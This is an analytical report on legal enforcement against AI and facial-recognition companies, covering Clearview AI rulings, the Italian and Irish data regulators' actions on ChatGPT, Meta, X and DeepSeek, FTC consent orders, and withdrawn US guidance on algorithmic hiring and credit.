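Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. It turns them into templates so that its customers, mostly police forces, can upload a picture of someone and find others of the same person. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and told it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it held.

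Clearview argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and the First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023. By then the company served only police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and the tribunal reasoned that data protection law does not regulate the activities of foreign states.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal held that the law applies to Clearview, a foreign company, because its processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that having foreign governments as customers does not exempt it. The ruling matters beyond facial recognition because many AI developers also collect British residents' data from abroad, although the analysis would differ for a developer that does not monitor people's behaviour.

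Clearview got permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than four years after the fine, the litigation has been only about whether the ICO could act, and no judge has decided whether Clearview broke British law.

Clearview has mostly avoided court in the EU. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Each authority could act alone because Clearview has no EU establishment. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch authority said that the company had not objected to the decision and could therefore no longer appeal. A fine that a company neither pays nor contests is no better evidence of the legal minimum than a settlement is.

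### Clearview AI in Canada

Four Canadian privacy commissioners investigated Clearview together and concluded in 2021 that its service was unlawful. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations, as Mondaq's *Alberta court clarifies consent and publicly available information in Clearview AI decision* explains, but the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia could issue orders. These three told Clearview to stop offering its service in their provinces, stop collecting residents' images and delete the ones it had.

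The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. Clearview did not pursue a freedom of expression argument there, but it did in Alberta, where the Court of King's Bench partly accepted it in May 2025.

The Alberta judge first sided with the regulator, holding that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview because its activities had a real and substantial connection to Alberta, even though it had no office there. The judge also found that the commissioner had reasonably read the exception for "publicly available" information as excluding social media. The regulations gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples of such information.

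Under that strict reading, the exception did not cover most of the web, so anyone who collected personal information there needed consent, including an ordinary search engine indexing pages. The judge held that the province could not justify so broad a restriction on freedom of expression, which Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. CANTECH Law's *Alberta Court declares that requiring consent for collecting information off the public* (2025) describes the declaration as covering collection from the public internet for reasonable purposes.

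Clearview still could not use the photographs, because Alberta's law separately requires a reasonable purpose. The commissioners had rejected Clearview's purpose, which they described as "mass identification and surveillance". The legal magazine Slaw compares the two rules to a belt and suspenders, because the second still barred Clearview's use when the first no longer did.

Other companies gained more from the case than Clearview did. Sookman (2025), in *Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law*, reads the judgment as leaving search engines free to use what people publish about themselves online. A developer that scrapes the web to train a chatbot could argue that its purpose, unlike Clearview's, is reasonable. The law firm BLG (2025) asked what the ruling might mean for the Canadian commissioners' investigation of ChatGPT. The developer's argument would be harder to apply in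 Europe, where the GDPR already offers legitimate interest as an alternative to consent.

### Where regulators and claimants won and lost

The table sorts the rulings by the ground for each decision. Bridges and the London claimants were private parties, although regulators intervened in both cases.

| Ground | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | ICO against Clearview, 2023 | ICO against Clearview, 2025 (under appeal); Alberta against Clearview |
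| Legal basis, or clarity of the rules | Hamburg; London claimants | Bridges |
| Necessity, proportionality or reasonable purpose | Hamburg; Bunnings; Bridges | British Columbia and Alberta against Clearview |
| Constitutional rights of the company | Alberta's consent rule | None |
| Notice, risk assessment and bias checks | None | Bunnings; Bridges |

Demands for notice, risk assessment and bias checks fared best in court. Judges can verify fairly easily whether a company put up a sign or wrote an assessment, and requiring either does not stop anyone from fighting crime. Even the Hamburg court, which rejected Caspar's order, suggested that he could have demanded logs and written rules. Orders to stop altogether survived only against Clearview, which built its business on photographs of people who had no dealings with it. This pattern is tentative, since it rests on a few cases from four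 legal systems.

The rulings on vague rules depended partly on who was complaining. Caspar could not object that a statute was too vague, because the court thought a regulator should not judge statutes. The Convention gives individuals that right, so Bridges could challenge the rules for police cameras as too vague. A regulator that believes the law itself is inadequate may therefore do better to support someone else's lawsuit, as the ICO did for Bridges, than to issue an order. But the claimant then decides what to argue, and the equality regulator that intervened in the London case had to accept a challenge that left out proportionality.

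## Bans, pauses and undertakings imposed on AI companies

Regulators often try to obtain safeguards before any judge has looked at the case, because court cases such as Clearview's can last for years and an AI developer can release several new products in that time. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has mostly used urgent orders, while Ireland's has mostly negotiated.

### How a regulator can act before a judgment

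The GDPR lets an authority provisionally restrict or ban a use of data, and the company must comply immediately. The company can ask a judge to suspend the order, but until the judge agrees it may have to close its service in that country. This risk gives it far more reason to accept the authority's demands than a possible fine years later.

An authority can also tell a company what it thinks is wrong with a planned product, in the hope that the company will postpone the launch. Because the authority issues no decision, the company has nothing to appeal. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for many large American technology companies, does much of its AI work this way. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this "supervision" as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product's design before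 the company starts using personal data. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the DPC has stressed that such contact gives nobody "carte blanche or advance approval".

If talks fail, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a use of data. Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows this when the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people. The company can end the case by giving an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator or the court. Breaking a promise to a court can be contempt, so an undertaking to the court may bind a company as firmly as an order would, even though no judge has decided that the law required what it promised.

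### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot, confirmed that users might also have seen other people's names and e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. The Garante opened an investigation after reading press reports.

The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI, recounts how its concerns soon went well beyond the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and sometimes produced false statements about them. It also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

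On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president issued an urgent order that provisionally stopped OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so the Garante had no lead authority to consult. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The first seven were due by 30 April.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
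|---|---|
| Publish a notice about the use of personal data for training, including the data of people who do not use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy and a help page on training |
| Let non-users in Italy object to the use of their data | Put a form for objections and deletion requests online for European users |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete their data if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by form or e-mail and said it was still researching correction |
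| Show users the notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their own chats | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask for users' ages and exclude minors | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed |
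| Submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May and carry it out by 30 September | Suggested five methods in May and chose an outside verification company in September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran a campaign that the Garante rejected |

OpenAI reported on 28 April, 29 days after the ban, that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. These conditions mostly required new web pages, links and forms, which cost little compared with losing the Italian market. OpenAI also offered its objection form beyond Italy, although the Garante had asked for it only for people connecting from Italy.

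The remaining conditions were harder to meet. OpenAI pointed out that European regulators had no common position on age verification, and the Garante answered that it was up to the company to choose a method. In September OpenAI said it would use Yoti, a firm that checks identity documents or estimates a person's age from a selfie. The selfie estimates are off by an average of 1.79 years, too much to reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

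For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and put a page on its website. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the regulator beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. The Garante replied in June that OpenAI's newspaper and television plans fell below expectations and were unlikely to reach the people concerned, and it refused to let OpenAI use the regulator's logo.

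### The €15 million fine

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and fined it €15 million on 2 November. It found that the company had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach of March 2023;
- failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis before it started training the models behind ChatGPT;
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data;
- set up no system for checking users' ages;
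- failed to carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Age checks and the earlier campaign, the conditions OpenAI had found hardest to meet, thus became grounds for the fine.

The Garante's finding on legal basis was narrow and concerned timing and proof. The first draft of the impact assessment OpenAI sent it was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT launched and even longer after training began. The Garante had itself allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest in April 2023, and six weeks after the fine the EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this ground can support training. Even if a court had upheld the finding, developers would have learned that they must document their legal basis in advance, but little about whether web-scale training is lawful.

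### The Rome judgment

OpenAI challenged the fine in court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 a single judge annulled the whole decision on the one-stop-shop ground alone.

The outcome depended on the dates. OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. The DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had charged the company and more than eight months before the fine. The Garante argued that this change did not affect breaches that were already over, which it said were subject to the rules in force when they occurred. It had sent the files on continuing breaches to the DPC and kept the others.

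The GDPR does not expressly address what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The judge relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Under the opinion, a company that creates its main establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority unless it has already taken a final decision. The Garante had not taken a final decision by February 2024, so the judge held that it should have transferred the whole case to the Irish authority.

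The Garante replied that the opinion concerned only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the questions before it arose "mainly" from such breaches. The judge thought instead that the EDPB had meant that a company is more likely to move during a long breach, and that "mainly" did not exclude finished ones. She also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

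She described the opinion as soft law that serves as an authoritative guide for judges and authorities. In practice she gave it more weight than *Grimaldi* requires, since that judgment obliges national courts only to take such texts into consideration. She reasoned that the GDPR and the opinion together defined the rule that the Garante had broken. The Garante therefore lost largely because of an opinion that the EDPB, of which it is a member, had adopted seven years earlier to settle questions of this kind.

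The judge released OpenAI's guarantee and left each side to pay its own legal costs, because the questions were new and she had not reached the merits. OpenAI therefore won completely in financial terms. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a client announcement by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls the case a landmark, but the ruling was made by one judge at first instance.

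### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by the law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga, criticises the ruling. An authority becomes the lead authority because a company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none during the period the Garante examined. Christakis and Monga therefore doubt that the DPC can punish breaches that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If they are right, the ruling took the case away from Italy, and no authority can now act on those breaches.

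The EDPB opinion provides for a transferred case to "continue" before the new lead authority, in cooperation with the others, which makes sense only if that authority may deal with what happened earlier. But the judge did not examine whether Ireland has this power, and an EDPB opinion cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR does not. Christakis and Monga think the point is unclear enough to go to the Court of Justice.

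PPC Land (2026) goes further and describes the ruling as a playbook. A foreign company could launch in Europe without an establishment, accept any emergency measures, and then open a subsidiary in a country of its choice before any authority reaches a final decision. OpenAI's case fits this sequence. When OpenAI announced the move to its Irish entity, ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted it as an attempt to reduce friction with regulators. However, there is no evidence that OpenAI planned the whole sequence, and it founded the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. The playbook also carries a risk, because any national authority can urgently ban a company without an establishment, as Italy's did with OpenAI.

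When PPC Land described the case in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. No appeal appears to have become public by early December. In September, imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported three Court of Cassation rulings that strengthen the Garante's position on procedural deadlines. Deadlines were not among OpenAI's ten grounds, so these rulings would not help the Garante with the one-stop shop.

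More than three years after the bug, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has shown no public sign of taking up the Italian case. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries for the year, into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, and none into OpenAI. The DPC may still be examining the files that other authorities sent.

### Meta's pause

Ireland's DPC dealt with Meta without issuing an order. In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train on users' public posts. The DPC raised several problems, noyb filed complaints, and Meta postponed the training in June. The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea point out that the DPC did not have to use section 134. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta attributed the delay to "regulatory unpredictability".

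The training began on 27 May 2025, after the EDPB had issued Opinion 28/2024 and Meta had revised its plans. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made by then:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025 and gave them more time before the training began.
- It made the objection form simpler, kept it open for more than a year, and made sure that it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
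- It explained how users could switch all their old posts from public to private, which would keep them out of the training.
- It added or improved measures to de-identify the data and to filter both the training data and the model's output.
- It updated its risk assessments and its assessment of legitimate interest.

When Meta resumed, it still trained on the same kind of public posts, relied on legitimate interest and used people's data unless they objected. Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, therefore seems to overstate the change in concluding that Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". Meta had already sent notices and offered an objection form in 2024, so the DPC improved these safeguards rather than introducing them. The clearest gains for users were more time and a working objection form.

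The pause also helped Meta. The Cologne court found that users could expect their posts to be used for AI training from the original start date in June 2024, so Meta could argue that almost a year of newer posts came from people who had fair warning.

LinkedIn went through a similar process more quickly. In March 2025 it told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to start training its own models on members' data in November. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, it changed the plan after the DPC's recommendations, partly by giving members clearer notices about the data and their right to opt out.

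### The court application against X

X, formerly Twitter, had already begun training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' posts in 2024, so it was too late to ask the company to postpone the launch. Kelly and O'Shea report that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had previously preferred informal requests and took X to court only after long discussions.

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. The law firm William Fry notes that this was the first time the DPC had used section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 to seek a ban on processing. Within days X undertook to suspend its use of the European posts it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made the undertaking permanent, and the DPC ended the case.

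The undertaking quickly took the posts out of use, which a fine for past training could not have done. But it covered only about twelve weeks of processing. No judge decided whether X had needed consent, whether its opt-out was good enough, or whether it could train on other posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into those wider questions.

The Data Protection Commission opened a second inquiry in February 2026, after users had reportedly made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission said it had been in contact with X since the first media reports some weeks earlier. It is examining, among other things, whether X had a legal basis and carried out an impact assessment. The 2024 undertaking concerned training data, so it did not cover what the finished chatbot did.

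### DeepSeek and Character.AI

On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued an urgent order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular in Europe. The Garante had asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, so the Garante barred it from using the data of people in Italy.

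The order resembled the one against ChatGPT, but DeepSeek did not negotiate. Christakis says the order effectively excluded a Chinese service from the Italian market. This protects future Italian users, but it produced no privacy notice, opt-out or age check that people elsewhere could use. An urgent ban leads to safeguards only if the company wants access to the market enough to add them.

The Rome judgment could also affect the DeepSeek investigations. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel, without a lead authority, because it has no EU establishment. Under the Rome judge's reasoning, DeepSeek could open a subsidiary in one member state, obtain recognition for it, and take every unfinished case away from the authorities that had done the work. Christakis and Monga use this example to argue that the Court of Justice should settle the question.

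The Garante has continued to fine other companies. Radiocor's *AI* reported in July 2026 that the Garante had fined Character Technologies €158,000. The American company runs Character.AI, which lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante found that the company gave users incomplete information and had weak age checks and protections for minors. The company was also late to assess the risks and to appoint an EU representative, as companies without an establishment in the EU must generally do. In 2025 the Garante had fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Neither company had an EU establishment when the Garante began investigating it, so the one-stop shop did not prevent the Garante from fining them.

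The Character.AI fine is about one per cent of the one OpenAI faced, and probably less than good age verification would cost a company with many young users. It may matter more as a warning that the Garante will check compliance, and as evidence that the regulator still asks first for notices, risk assessments and age checks.

### Amazon's fine in Luxembourg

A few days before the Rome judgment, the Administrative Court in Luxembourg annulled an even larger fine of €746 million. The country's data protection authority, the CNPD, had imposed it on Amazon in 2021 for targeting advertising at people without proper consent. The case did not concern an AI developer, but it is a useful comparison because the judges did examine the substance.

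According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely upheld the CNPD's findings that Amazon had broken the GDPR. It annulled the fine because the CNPD had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or the amount was proportionate. The Court of Justice had held in December 2023 that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. When the CNPD decided the case two years earlier, it treated the breach alone as sufficient, which was a common view at the time. The case went back to the CNPD, which can assess fault and impose a new fine.

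| | Amazon in Luxembourg | OpenAI in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €746 million (2021) | €15 million (2024) |
| Why the court annulled it | The authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality | The wrong authority had imposed it |
| Whether the company broke the GDPR | Largely yes | Undecided |
| What can happen next | The same authority can decide again | The Irish authority may take the case, if it has the power |

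PPC Land adds the two sums to report that courts erased €761 million in a single week, but the judgments have little in common. Other advertisers can learn from the Luxembourg ruling that the practices it condemned are unlawful, while the Rome ruling gives AI developers no guidance on training data or age checks.

### Pressure or formal decisions

Christakis concludes from these cases that Europe's formal enforcement against generative AI has produced almost nothing, while pressure short of a final penalty has changed products that hundreds of millions of people use. He credits the Italian ban with ChatGPT's privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks, and doubts that OpenAI would have added any of them voluntarily.

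The evidence is strongest for the Italian ban. OpenAI's changes matched the Garante's conditions one by one and came two days before the deadline, so the company is unlikely to have made them all that month without the ban. The effect on age checks was weaker than his account suggests, because in April 2023 OpenAI only asked users for their date of birth, which a child can falsify. His claim that the investigations also pushed OpenAI to open a European establishment is plausible but harder to test, because a company with millions of European customers has other reasons to open one. The Garante later lost its case because of that establishment.

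His description of formal enforcement as nearly empty also needs some qualification, because it omits the Replika fine and predates the fine on Character.AI. In November 2026 the Garante also fined Meta €805 million (Garante Privacy, *Facebook*, 2026). imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports that a Facebook feature had used photos and videos from the galleries of Android phones without specific consent. Meta has 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for consent separately. The Italian authority may have been able to act against a company based in Dublin because access to data stored on a phone falls under a separate EU directive, outside the one-stop shop.

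Authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, but courts have annulled or companies are contesting about €2.8 billion of that, according to figures from the firm Alliance Risk cited by PPC Land. noyb reported that only 0.6 per cent of the Irish fines against large companies had been paid. This is partly because the DPC can pass a fine to the state only after a court has confirmed it, and appeals take years. The figure therefore does not show that the DPC fails to collect money that companies already owe.

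The objection to relying on pressure is that it leaves the law unchanged. Christakis accepts this and distinguishes between improving particular practices and setting precedents that clarify the rules for the whole market. Meta, LinkedIn and X each reached a separate arrangement with the DPC. A smaller developer cannot read those discussions or tell which changes the GDPR required and which ones the company offered to satisfy the regulator. A demand that goes beyond the law is also likely to stand, because the only company that could challenge it has already agreed to it.

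Informal arrangements also leave users with no decision to challenge in court, whereas the SCHUFA ruling lets them ask for a full review of an authority's binding decision. They can file a complaint to try to force a binding decision, as noyb often does, but that may take years. noyb also distrusts the DPC and protested in 2025 when Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Meta, became one of the DPC's three commissioners. Her appointment cannot explain how the DPC handled Meta's AI training, because she took office months after the training began, but private negotiations make such suspicions difficult to disprove.

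Formal decisions do not always settle the law. The Garante's case against OpenAI lasted almost three years, from the first ban to the judgment, and settled only which authority should have acted. The Luxembourg case took nearly five years and clarified more. Combining the methods may work best. The DPC did this when it asked the EDPB for a public opinion during Meta's pause, and again when it opened an inquiry into X after accepting the undertaking.

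The newest case from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concerns AI agents that read people's e-mail and messages. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several global technology companies had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private communications, but have now promised not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR, partly because people who write to an agent's user don't know that the agent is reading their messages. That view seems well founded for people who never agreed to anything, but no court has confirmed it. The DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms of their promises, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep them.

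## American agencies: guidance, settlements and withdrawal

Companies made their promises to the Irish regulator about AI agents privately. In the United States, the FTC publishes the terms of its settlements and can seek penalties from a company that breaks them. Through settlements, it has made companies delete AI models and stop using facial recognition. American agencies can also drop a demand quickly, and have dropped several since January 2025.

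### How a consent order works

The Federal Trade Commission Act does not mention AI. Section 5 of the Act, which the FTC enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

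The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so it usually tries to get an order that it can enforce later. Most companies settle:

1. FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint and a proposed order.
2. The company signs, usually without admitting the allegations, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court.
3. The commissioners vote to accept the settlement, invite public comments for 30 days, and vote again to make the order final.
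4. The order typically lasts twenty years, and the company risks a penalty each time it breaks the terms.

A court has to find a breach before it imposes a remedy, but a settlement only requires both sides to agree. In some FTC settlements, a federal judge signs the order without deciding whether the company broke the law. In a 1986 case about Cleveland's firefighters, the Supreme Court accepted that such an agreed order can go further than anything the judge could have ordered after a trial.

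A consent order binds only the company that signed it. When the FTC wins a contested case before its own tribunal, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, but Congress excluded consent orders from that power. Other companies' lawyers still read the orders to find out what the FTC might ask of their clients.

### Orders to delete algorithms

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition software for business customers. Under a settlement announced in January 2021 and made final that May, it had to delete former users' photos, the face templates it had made without express consent, and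 any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a similar case in March 2022. The US government alleged that the company's weight-loss app Kurbo, which was aimed at children as young as eight, had collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built with that data.

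The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023 over its use of facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC, false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them.

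No court appears to have decided, in a contested case, whether Section 5 allows the FTC to demand that a company destroy a model. The FTC could argue that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained by deception. A company could reply that deletion punishes past conduct, and cite a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that one of the FTC's main powers to sue covers injunctions but not repayment of money.

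These companies also had little reason to argue the point. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said its newest model had not used the Ever photos. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, and it closed its last shops in 2025, long before the ban was due to end. A frontier AI company told to destroy its main model would lose far more by settling, so it would be much more likely to go to court.

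### LabMD and the problem of "reasonable" safeguards

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, was one of the few companies that fought the FTC. Its billing manager had installed a file-sharing program on her work computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a document with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm called Tiversa found the document, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive it. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

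In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. Breaking an FTC order could then cost up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued, so the judges held that a company must be able to tell what the order prohibits. They imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's programme lacked some measure. Experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it, and the judge would be unable to tell from the order who was right. If the judge required the measure anyway, the FTC could come back to ask for another, and then another, until the court was in effect running the business.

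The judges thought that a narrower order would have been easy to enforce, such as one telling LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. They assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair. The ruling therefore limits how the FTC may write an order but leaves open how much security the law requires. LabMD had gone out of business by the time it won, and the ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

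For AI, the ruling favours orders that a judge can check, such as a ban on facial recognition or an instruction to delete every model trained on a particular set of photos. An order to keep "reasonable safeguards" on a chatbot is unclear. Suppose a company under such an order releases a new model that gives a teenager dangerous advice about self-harm. If the FTC argued that the company should have tested the model with simulated teenage users, and the company replied that its filters were enough, the FTC would probably lose in Atlanta.

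The FTC can avoid this by writing the test into the order. In 2020 it announced that it had made its data security orders more specific, partly because of *LabMD*. But specific technical instructions become outdated, and a twenty-year order could end up requiring tests designed for chatbots no longer in use.

### The Rytr order lasted a year

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could also draft customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave users the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and that offering it was unfair. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled without admitting liability and accepted a ban on offering any AI service for generating reviews or testimonials, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order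 Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of its two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

President Trump took office five weeks later and made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, the first it cancelled under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The vote was 2–0, as Trump had dismissed the Democratic commissioners that March.

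The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists the ways a company can be liable for a tool that others use to deceive. It can supply deceptive marketing material, sell something inherently deceptive, or know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one, and it accepted that the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. On unfairness, they found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial injury. They also repeated Ferguson's objection that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

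The FTC therefore declared that its own demand had gone beyond the law. Two commissioners took that view, though three had taken the opposite view a year before, and no court ruled on the question. The point about knowledge is strong, but a complaint written to accompany a settlement often leaves out evidence that the agency would need at trial, so gaps in it don't prove that the case was weak.

The order was also easy to withdraw. The FTC can cancel an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it. It normally must give the company 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived that right. People who might have read fake reviews were not parties to the case.

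### Withdrawn guidance on hiring and credit

In May 2023 the EEOC published advice on how Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, applies to hiring software. The advice dealt with disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice rejects one group much more often than another and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job. The EEOC described a rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If software advances 60 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the second rate is half the first, which is below that level. The EEOC also advised that an employer could be responsible for a tool bought from a vendor.

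The EEOC removed this advice from its website in late January 2025, days after Trump's order on removing barriers to AI. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact less priority in their enforcement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on credit decisions made by complex algorithms. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, and the CFPB said a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain. In May 2025 the agency withdrew both circulars, along with more than sixty other guidance documents.

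| Demand | Issued | Withdrawn | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order against Rytr | December 2024 | December 2025 | Section 5 |
| EEOC advice on hiring software | May 2023 | January 2025 | Title VII, including its provisions on disparate impact |
| CFPB circulars on credit algorithms | May 2022 and September 2023 | May 2025 | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation under it |

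The withdrawal of the CFPB circulars changed the legal minimum least, because the binding regulation still bars lenders from telling an applicant only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A bank that stopped explaining its algorithm's decisions in May 2025 would still have been breaking the law, though it would have had less reason to expect a federal investigation. The EEOC's advice on disparate impact also rested on a statute, and removing the advice from the agency's website did not change that statute.

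### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday sells software and does not hire the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered it. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. That July, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and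 advancing candidates.

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which rests on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that this came just over three weeks after Trump's order. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted fewer federal cases of this kind and more from state agencies and private claimants. The president can tell agencies which cases to bring, but applicants can still sue under a statute.

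Workday also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 judgment that ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. It argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts had held. The same California court had ruled the other way in 2017, and Workday argued that *Loper Bright* undermined that ruling. Judge Lin disagreed, HR Dive reports. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on the point before the end of the case, so a higher court could still decide it.

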